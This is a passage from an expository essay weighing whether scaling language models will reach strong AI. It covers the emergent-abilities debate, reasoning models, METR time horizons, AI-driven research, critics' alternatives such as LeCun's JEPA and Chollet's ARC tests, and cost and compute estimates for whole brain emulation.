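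Forecasts of test scores have improved since then. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports predicting scores for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation as those used to fit the curve, with an average error below three percentage points. But the researchers fitted the curve only to models that already scored at least five points above chance. They could forecast how fast an ability would grow once a model had some of it, which is easier than forecasting when it would first appear.

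### The dispute over sudden abilities

For a few years, researchers argued about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), counts 137 examples on their list. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. LaMDA, another model family, needed about 10²³, so the threshold did not depend on the task alone.

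Supporters of scaling have an especially useful example in the Word in Context test, where a model has to say whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Its developers suggested that its design might be at fault and proposed a network that reads text in both directions. But greater scale turned out to be enough, as Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

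*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, explains the jump in scores differently, as a result of giving no credit for partly correct answers. If a task requires five correct digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability of roughly p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent.

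They tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In a large collection of tests called BIG-Bench, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already seen the loss on six such tasks improve while the scores stayed flat, but they did not think scoring explained everything, because abrupt gains also appeared on tasks that did not require long answers.

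Later work supports a position between the two. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the Stanford paper had fully ruled out emergence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, the choice of measure explains some sudden abilities but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes on continuous measures, including inside a network during a single training run. For example, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time. However, a sudden change during training is not quite the same as a sudden difference between small and large models.

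*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a possible link between loss and ability found by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues. On certain tasks, models of different sizes performed near chance until their loss fell below a particular value, however the researchers scored the answers. A forecaster who knew that value could turn a prediction of loss into a prediction of ability, but she would learn it only after some model had passed it. The Stanford result is less reassuring for the same reason, since a measure that shows smooth progress is of little use to a forecaster who discovers it after the ability has arrived.

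This leaves supporters of scaling with an argument that is hard to refute. Wei and colleagues called tasks that models cannot yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". That expectation would have been right for Word in Context. But supporters can say the same about any failure, including one that no amount of scaling would fix, so the argument needs a limit. They could set one by stating in advance how much more computation they would try before accepting that the design is at fault.

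### What developers have added since 2024

Following the scaling law also requires ever more data. The hypothetical model above needs 14 trillion tokens, and a model trained with another hundred times as much computation, divided in the same way, would need 140 trillion. In the RAND report *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Alkire and Ahmadi (2025) expected small, specialised systems to dominate if developers ran out of data, or if new algorithms could not use additional data efficiently. They thought larger models would remain important only if developers solved both problems, so in their view continued scaling depends on new methods.

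The most important additions since 2024 partly meet this need. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program checks each of the model's attempts against a known answer or with a test, so nobody has to write out a solution. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the method in January 2025. Training this way raised the score of its model R1-Zero, which started as an ordinary pretrained model, from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

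Models trained like this are often called reasoning models, and they write long passages of working before they answer. A standard transformer does a roughly similar amount of computation for each token, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working can do far more computation than one that answers at once. Developers have also trained models to use tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the output is added to the text the model reads next. This lets a model run a program it has written, read the error message and try again.

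There is a good case that these additions continue the same route. The network is still usually a transformer, pretraining still comes first, and the additions are forms of search and learning, the two methods that Sutton recommended. Researchers could also see the beginnings of reasoning models early. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to write out intermediate steps helped it solve mathematical word problems, but only if the model had been trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Reasoning models were later trained to write out such steps.

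Reinforcement learning arguably departs from this route because it changes what the model learns from. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, while reinforcement learning rewards it for succeeding at a task. The scaling law for text does not cover this kind of training, and someone who extrapolated it in 2022 would not have foreseen the method or its effects. The method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Success in those fields does not guarantee similar progress in running a company or judging a legal argument.

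Experiments have given conflicting results on how much reinforcement learning adds to a model's abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better when allowed few attempts, but the original models solved at least as many problems when allowed very many, which suggests that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Researchers at Nvidia then trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems the original model never did. Pretraining still sets the limit on what a model can do if the first result holds in general, but if the Nvidia result is more typical, developers have found a second way to turn computation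 into ability.

The additions fit Sutton's broad lesson, but not the narrower forecast that larger models trained on more text would be enough. A supporter of scaling who accepts them as part of the route should expect to accept others, and the more of these she expects, the less she can predict about the design of the first strong AI.

### METR's time horizons

METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure progress without depending on any one method. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run models on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates a model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Task length here means the time people need, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task much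 sooner.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, one of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon rose more than 270-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months.

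METR notes several limits to these figures. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a correction that lowered the values for recent models, including GPT-5, by up to 20 percent. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is approximate. A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for most work, and METR's horizons for 80 percent success are several times shorter. Most of the tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much ordinary work lacks. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and METR's task set has much the same problem.

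The trend is good evidence that developers have kept finding ways to make language models more capable, but weaker evidence about which methods matter. In METR's January table, the horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Growth sped up as developers introduced reasoning models and trained them to use tools, so greater size alone may not explain it. Companies also publish little about how they build their leading models. If one of them had replaced much of the transformer, the trend could have continued just as smoothly, and outsiders might not have known.

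### AI systems that do AI research

Supporters of scaling also argue that if today's systems lack some essential idea, the systems may help to find it. On this view, language models only need to become good enough at AI research to discover what is missing, even if they can't become strong AI just by growing larger, and every improvement in them would make that discovery more likely.

Genewein and colleagues list work by AI systems that makes this more plausible than it was even a year ago. In mathematics, AI systems have produced a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and hundreds of manuscripts, many with computer-checkable proofs. They have also produced faster algorithms for multiplying matrices and improved circuits for chips. Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, so these last two results could speed up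 AI development directly. Genewein and colleagues also think it plausible that AI systems are already improving their successors' training data.

If better AI speeds up research, and that research produces better AI, progress could accelerate. In the extreme case, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Genewein and colleagues warn that this is a strong assumption, because in real systems some obstacle usually slows growth. One likely obstacle is the time experiments take. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to thinking and programming, and the other half to waiting for training runs. If AI makes the first half ten times faster and leaves the second unchanged, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster (1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5)).

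Finding a new learning design may also be harder to automate than proving theorems. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, and a programmer can time a faster algorithm in minutes. Testing whether a new design beats the transformer at scale requires training a large model, because an advantage in small models may disappear in large ones. AI systems doing this research would need the same expensive experiments as human researchers, although better forecasts from small runs, such as those for Delphi, would reduce how many they need.

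If AI systems find the missing idea, supporters of scaling could fairly say that scaling led to strong AI, since it produced the systems that found it. Their forecast of the design could still be wrong, because a transformer might discover a learning system that works on quite different principles, and that system might be the first strong AI. People would then have predicted the route correctly as far as the automated laboratory, but would have known no more than MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker about what the laboratory would produce.

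## The case that a different learning design is needed

Supporters of scaling can leave an automated laboratory to find the missing idea, but their critics think they can already say roughly what it is. The critics object that today's models learn from the wrong things, stop learning before they are put to use, or lack some kind of reasoning that more text will never supply. Few of them want to give up neural networks or large computers.

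### Five accounts of what is missing

Yann LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model that a machine can plan with. A language model can describe what happens when a gripper closes on a cup, but LeCun wants a machine that predicts the result of each possible movement and picks the best one. He left Meta in late 2025 and now works on this at a start-up, AMI Labs. In September 2026 he repeated his case against language models to an audience in Paris, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

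Supporters of scaling like to quote Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, but Sutton wants a machine that learns from its own experience. It would act toward a goal, observe the results and keep adjusting its parameters for as long as it runs. David Silver, his former student, has founded a company on a similar idea. Silver's 2017 program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate, and beat the leading chess program, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of practice games, whereas nobody has a simulator that good for running a hospital.

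François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, thinks the field is wrong to measure intelligence by skill at particular tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a certain level at chess after a hundred games while the other needs a hundred million. They are then equally skilled at chess, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. A high score on a familiar kind of test is therefore little evidence of intelligence, because it could come from prior knowledge or extensive practice.

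Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes the related complaint that models generalise much worse than people, so they can excel at competition problems and still make silly mistakes in ordinary work. Driving shows how much less practice people can get than machines. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, and Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. A learner averaging 30 miles an hour would cover 1,500 miles in those 50 hours, so Waymo's system has had over 130,000 times as much practice. This comparison makes the learner look more efficient than they are, because they have also spent sixteen years watching things move and have a brain that evolution shaped for doing so.

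Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks need symbols, by which he means explicit variables and rules that apply to every case, including unfamiliar ones. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a small network that was trained to copy binary numbers, but only on even ones, which end in 0. Given an odd number, it still put a 0 at the end, because the last digit had been 0 in every training example. A person who understood the rule "the output equals the input" would not make that mistake. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with software that handles such rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI.

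### How many researchers agree

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, according to TechSpot. The 24 researchers on the association's panel listed defects much like those the critics name. According to The Decoder, they said that present systems plan poorly over long periods, cannot learn continuously and lack a structured memory of past episodes.

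The question behind the 76 percent covered all current approaches to AI, though people often cite the result as a verdict on language models. Someone who expected scaling to succeed with one modest addition could have given the same answer as LeCun. About 67 percent of the respondents worked in universities and only 19 percent in corporate research, where nearly all the largest models come from. Respondents could also skip topics, and only 36 percent answered the questions for *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the report. If the same share answered the AGI question, the 76 percent amounts to about 130 people. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were only months old.

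RAND's *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence* (April 2025) was also sceptical. The American Enterprise Institute's *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025) summarises RAND's reasons. Language models are confident when they are wrong, and they can fail when someone rewords a simple problem, which suggests that they have memorised answers. Good training text is also limited, and energy is expensive. The RAND report recommends that the United States back several designs at once, including neural networks with physical laws built in and brain-inspired computing. That advice makes sense as long as nobody knows which design will work, even if RAND is wrong about language models.

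### How LeCun's design learns

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict where every blade of grass will be, which is impossible and rarely useful. A JEPA instead turns each frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the embedding of the next frame. If training goes well, the embedding keeps what helps with prediction, such as the path of a ball, and leaves out details like the movement of the grass.

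Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small version with two networks. The encoder turns the current frame into an embedding zₜ of 192 numbers. The predictor takes zₜ and the robot's action aₜ and guesses the next embedding, ẑₜ₊₁. The encoder then processes the real next frame, which gives zₜ₊₁, and training reduces the squared distance between the two:

L_pred = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

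On its own, this objective fails because a JEPA's encoder computes both the predictor's input and its target, so training can make the task trivial. By contrast, a language model's target is a word already in the text, which training cannot change. If the JEPA's encoder gives every frame the same embedding, say 192 zeros, the predictor can always output zeros, and the loss is exactly zero although the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. In partial collapse, the embeddings vary in only some of the available dimensions.

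*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) avoided collapse indirectly, by computing the targets with a second encoder whose parameters are a slow moving average of the first one's. The training algorithm never adjusts this second encoder to reduce the error, so it cannot directly push the targets towards a constant. This works, but Maes and colleagues note that the theory remains limited, because the method does not in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

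Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced this method with an explicit penalty, which Maes and colleagues also use:

L = L_pred + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Z is a batch of embeddings, and λ, usually 0.1, sets the strength of the penalty. SIGReg measures how far the embeddings are from an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points with the same bell-curve spread in every direction. Testing the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions directly is hard, so the program projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and checks whether the numbers from each projection follow a bell curve. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a cloud that passes in every possible direction must be an isotropic Gaussian. If all the embeddings are identical, each projection gives one number repeated, and the penalty is large. The encoder therefore has to keep different frames apart while keeping the next frame predictable,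 which pushes it to record how the scene changes.

Balestriero and LeCun chose this shape because they could prove that it keeps errors low on later tasks that are not known in advance. The proof does not guarantee that the penalty produces the shape. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, built batches of 256 embeddings that filled only 32 of 64 dimensions and tuned them to score well. Of these half-collapsed batches, 90 percent passed the check. Checking more directions did not help, but using larger batches did. They also argue that the round cloud is the wrong target, because real tasks have structure that an uneven cloud can capture. With their own penalty, an image encoder matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants after 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

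So the explicit penalty prevents complete collapse but does not always prevent partial collapse. Researchers were still revising the basic JEPA objective in November 2026, whereas language model developers have kept the same objective, next-token prediction, through years of scaling.

To plan, a JEPA needs a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into an embedding. The program runs many random sequences of actions through the predictor, keeps those that end nearest to the goal's embedding, generates new ones around them and repeats. The robot carries out only the first action or first few actions before the program takes in a new image and plans again, because prediction errors build up with every predicted step.

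### What JEPA systems have done

In the best-known demonstration, Assran and colleagues trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, and then a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65 to 80 percent of attempts, according to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026).

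The researchers had done some of the planning, however. For each pick-and-place task, they gave the robot pictures of the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final goal. They also fixed how many steps the robot would take toward each. Breaking a job into stages like this is a large part of what LeCun says language models cannot do.

LeWorldModel is much smaller, with 15 million parameters, and one graphics processor can train it in a few hours. It makes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a rival system built on a large pretrained vision model. Maes and colleagues also tested whether it had learned some physics. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but not significantly when an object changed colour. The system did worse than its rivals on the easiest task, moving between two rooms, and could plan only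 a short way ahead.

Two projects from October 2026 try to extend that range. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one model both to predict what will happen and to suggest actions, so the search starts from sensible moves. It reports, from an analysis of what the model learned, that the suggested actions guide the planning effectively. TuttoTech describes H-JEPA as a stack of several JEPAs. The top one predicts furthest ahead, and its predictions become goals for the one below. If this works on real robots, people will no longer have to supply the intermediate pictures.

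A JEPA's single prediction also poorly suits situations that have several possible outcomes, such as a ball balanced on a ridge. Researchers have proposed a version that represents several possible futures, but *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, notes that they have so far studied it only in theory and on toy problems.

These results show that prediction in embeddings can guide a robot with little robot data. They are much weaker evidence about strong AI, because nearly all the tasks involve moving objects or navigating small spaces. Assran and colleagues connected their system to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos. The system's encoder and predictor are also transformers, and it benefits from scaling too. Its accuracy on six image and video tests rose by four points with more data, a larger model, longer training and higher resolution.

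Other builders of world models reject part of his design. PAN 2, which a university institute in Abu Dhabi released in November 2026, predicts an internal representation but then reconstructs the video from it, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). Reconstruction makes collapse much less of a problem, because the model can't rebuild different scenes from the same list of zeros. The drawback is that the model must again handle visual detail.

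### Program search, symbols and learning during use

Chollet's preferred method is to have a computer search for a short program that turns each example input into the right output. The program is an exact rule, so it can work on cases unlike the examples, and the computer can check it before using it. The difficulty is that with 100 possible instructions at each step, there are 100⁸, or ten thousand trillion, programs of eight steps. Chollet wants neural networks to supply an intuition for which instructions are plausible, so that a rigorous search has fewer programs to test. If a network could narrow the choice to three instructions at each step, only 3⁸ = 6,561 programs would remain.

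Language models can already take part in such a search. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each of Chollet's puzzles and kept those that fitted the examples. He got about half of a public set right, far more than GPT-4o got by answering directly. Chollet could take this as evidence for program search, but a supporter of scaling could reply that an ordinary language model wrote the programs.

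Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* that language models reason deeply only in mathematics and coding, where people had already worked out rigorous abstractions. They want people to build similar abstractions for other fields, including maps of how concepts relate, and use them to train small specialist models. Other programs would pass each task to the right specialist. This plan would need far more human labour than training on whatever text exists.

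Sutton wants systems to learn during use, but this faces a different obstacle. Networks that keep training tend to lose old skills and can also lose the ability to learn new ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of small image-recognition tasks in sequence. In one experiment, accuracy fell from about 89 percent on an early task to about 77 percent on the 2,000th, roughly the level of a far simpler model. Resetting a few little-used units at each step largely prevented the decline. Nobody has shown publicly that this method is enough for a frontier language model.

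Developers currently work around the problem by letting the model write notes on what it has learned, which the software adds to its input the next time. This takes few resources, and the notes are easy to inspect, but the model has to reread them each time, and they can't capture a skill that is hard to put into words.

### The money behind the alternatives

Investors committed more than $3 billion to these ideas in 2026. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Transformer reports over $1 billion for Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, $1 billion for Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and $310 million for the world-model company Odyssey. It also reports $13.5 million for Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic reasoning.

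The money pays for a serious test of each idea, but it is weak evidence that any of them will work. Ineffable has no product, and AMI Labs raised its money with no plan for revenue. Odyssey's own chief executive compares today's general world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Unreasonable Labs has an early result, a sheet patterned on a butterfly's wing that is strong, flexible and light. When two journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced something similar that they found passable, though they had no training in the field.

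A new design might also come from a company that is scaling the old one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

### Constantin's obstacles

In 2017 the mathematician Sarah Constantin argued that if strong AI came within about a century, it would need a conceptual breakthrough as large as neural networks. She gave her reasons in enough detail for readers to check them.

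One obstacle Constantin identified was logic. People can reason with statements such as "all men are mortal", which cover any number of cases, but nobody knew how to assign coherent probabilities to such statements in general. Since a neural network is a simplified kind of probability model, she concluded that nobody knew how to make networks handle them either. AI systems have since largely overcome this obstacle in practice, and now write long mathematical proofs, full of "for all" and "there exists", that a computer can check line by line. Developers trained models on text in which people had already reasoned this way, then rewarded them for correct answers, without solving the problem in probability theory. The networks learned the ability even though, as Constantin correctly argued, nobody knew how to build it in.

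Constantin also doubted that networks would form concepts. A concept such as "man" should still apply when the pictures come from a different camera, so it is more than a cluster of similar pictures. Models now recognise the same kinds of object in photographs, drawings and text, so this obstacle has at least weakened. The evidence about their internal representations is mixed. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board, and found that its internal activity represented the positions of the pieces. But another group trained transformers on taxi routes in New York until their directions were almost perfect, and found that the map implied by those directions contained streets that could not exist. When the researchers closed 1 percent of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. Learning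 to give directions without learning the layout of the city is close to the failure she feared.

More broadly, she doubted that anyone could get intelligence "by accident" from a large network without first understanding how concepts work. She compared this to hoping that a cure for cancer would emerge from enough biological data. Developers have since obtained a wide range of abilities that they cannot explain, so her view was wrong as a general rule.

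Her conclusion is still open, because strong AI has not arrived. She also thought the field would very likely need at least minor advances, such as new types of network. The transformer, which appeared that same year, was a minor advance by her scale. Since then, minor advances and a great deal of computation have overcome much of what she expected to require a major advance.

### Other predictions that failed

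LeCun said in a 2022 interview that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes it down. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. He could argue that describing the movement is different from controlling an arm, but that is a narrower claim.

He has also argued that errors must ruin long answers. If each token has an independent chance e of being a fatal mistake, the chance that n tokens contain none is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1 percent and n at 10,000, that is about 1 in 22,000. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reasoning models often write 10,000 tokens and still reach the right answer because they can detect and correct mistakes. Errors build up in a JEPA's predictions in much the same way, and its designers correct for this by having the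 robot look again and replan.

Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In 2025 he argued that newer models had vindicated him because they now did much of their work by calling ordinary software, which makes them partly symbolic. His argument has some merit, but he had expected researchers to need a new way of combining neural networks with symbolic systems, and the symbolic part is mostly a standard programming language that the network learned to use.

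### The ARC tests

Chollet designed a test, ARC, to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, is a harder set of the same kind of puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve every game.

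| Test | Date | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% | early reasoning models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | 95.0% | OpenAI's own table |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | best leading model at release |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.16% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's memory features |

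The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports the ARC-AGI-3 figures in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that passes it each screen and manages its memory. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the fair score to compare with other models. The same model scored far higher when the harness managed its history the way OpenAI had designed, which shows how much the score depends on memory.

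These scores are the strongest evidence against the critics. The puzzles test the ability that Chollet said was missing, and language models with additional training rose from near zero to high scores in sixteen months on one version and six months on the other. Developers can train models on the public puzzles and on thousands more that they generate, so by Chollet's definition the scores show less intelligence than they would without that practice. Practice explains less of the result on ARC-AGI-3, because the scored games are unfamiliar and the model has to learn each one as it plays.

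Chollet's reply dates from 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on the original test. He called the result a real breakthrough but suggested that the model was searching through possible chains of reasoning, much as his own method searches through programs. He added that AGI will have arrived only when no one can devise tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. In September 2026 the foundation said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and Marcus denied that it was. LeCun did not soften his view when he spoke in Paris two weeks after the Astra results.

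Chollet's standard is reasonable, but we can't use it to predict which design will meet it. He could replace each test that models pass with a harder one, and models might pass every new test without any change of design. How long each test lasts is better evidence. The original ARC lasted five years, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in six months.

The case for scaling would be much weaker if the leading language models still failed a test that ordinary people pass in an afternoon, even after two years and a hundredfold increase in training compute. It would be even weaker if a JEPA or a system like Silver's then passed the test with far less compute. The critics' case would weaken just as much if a language model with frozen parameters and a file of notes spent six months in a job that its training hadn't covered and improved as fast as a capable new employee.

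## Routes that start from the brain: emulation, neuromorphic hardware and brain-like algorithms

The human brain already learns the way critics of language models want machines to learn. It keeps learning throughout life, needs little practice and runs on about 20 watts. Engineers could copy a whole brain, build chips that work like one, or write programs that borrow only its way of learning. The chips need just a rough model of a neuron, while the programs would need a theory of how the brain learns but perhaps no brain scan.

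### Copying a brain

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a detailed roadmap for copying a brain. It distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces only a system's results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal steps that lead to them. Software that runs old console games on a modern computer is an emulation in this sense, because it copies what the console did with its stored bits. It doesn't copy the voltages in the circuits, which don't affect the game.

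Emulation would start with scanning a dead brain. Technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are 50 nanometres across or less, and experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford thought the scan would have to distinguish blocks of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. A human brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres contains roughly 10²¹ such blocks, which would take up a billion terabytes at one byte each.

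Software would then turn the images into a model by correcting distortions, following each fibre from slice to slice, finding the synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other) and estimating how each synapse behaves. The estimates are the most doubtful part, because an electron microscope shows a synapse's shape but little of its chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested trying this on tissue whose function researchers already know.

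Finally, a computer would run the model, updating every part many times a second. The model would also need a simulated body and surroundings, because people deprived of sensation start to think and perceive poorly within days. Simulating these would take little extra computing power.

Brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system can be modelled at one scale without tracking every detail at smaller scales. A programmer can ignore individual electrons because the logic of a computer doesn't depend on what each one does. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies change large ones, so a model that leaves out the small ones goes wrong. If the brain has no such separation at any scale, emulation is impossible in practice.

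### How much computation a brain needs

The computer required depends on how much detail the emulation can safely leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirement at several levels:

| What the model tracks | Parts to update | Updates per second | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹³ | 10² | 10¹⁵ |
| Each neuron's pulses | 10¹⁵ | 10³ | 10¹⁸ |
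| Voltages and currents inside each neuron | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| The above, plus chemical concentrations | 10¹⁸ | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of parts grows by a factor of 10¹², the number of updates by 10¹³, and the work per update from one operation to a thousand, so the total grows by a factor of 10²⁸. At ten operations per update, the second row should come to 10¹⁹, ten times the printed total, but an error of that size hardly matters when the figures are this rough.

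Most of the workshop's participants expected the right level to lie somewhere between the second row and the fourth. El Capitan, a supercomputer in California, does about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. If an emulation only has to model neurons' pulses, existing machines are roughly fast enough to emulate a human brain. If it has to model the chemical concentrations too, it would take about six million El Capitans. Researchers can find out which is true only by emulating small pieces of brain at different levels and seeing which of them behave correctly, not by building faster computers.

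Other estimates cover the computation needed to do the brain's work by any method. The roboticist Hans Moravec took the number of instructions a program needs to do the retina's image processing and scaled it up to the whole brain, which gave about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. At the other extreme, the physicist Jack Tuszynski counted the possible switching of protein structures inside neurons and got 10²⁸ a second. Moravec's figure would be far too low for an emulation that has to track every synapse, but it may be a reasonable guess for a program that uses the brain's methods without simulating its biology.

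### From a fly to a cubic millimetre of mouse

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, a map of about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Software traced the fibres, and people then spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly 620,000 times as many. If the correction work grew in proportion to the number of neurons, it would take about 20 million person-years. The gap in synapses is larger, at 20 million-fold, using Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁵ for a person.

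The MICrONS project, which published its main results in April 2025, mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of the mouse's brain and less than a millionth of a human one. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, though people have corrected the reconstructions of only some of the neurons. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they have both the wiring and the activity of many cells.

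The recordings were useful even without the wiring. A related group trained an artificial neural network on recordings from several mice, and it learned to predict how a mouse's neurons would respond to new videos. This ordinary machine-learning model reproduces what the cells do but not how they do it, so it is a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.

A whole mouse brain is the obvious next step. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging one would cost $200–300 million and that paying people to correct the tracing errors would add $7–21 billion. A human brain has over 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse's 70 million, so at the same cost per neuron the corrections alone would cost between $9 trillion and $26 trillion. Since nearly all of the cost is labour, software that makes fewer tracing errors would reduce it much more than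 a better microscope would, and when emulation becomes affordable may depend on progress in AI.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, nearly two decades after the Oxford roadmap, and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The key findings, published online as *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), list data as the main obstacle, ahead of computers and algorithms. No one has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. For animals with under a million neurons, such as flies and bees, the report describes a faithful emulation as increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

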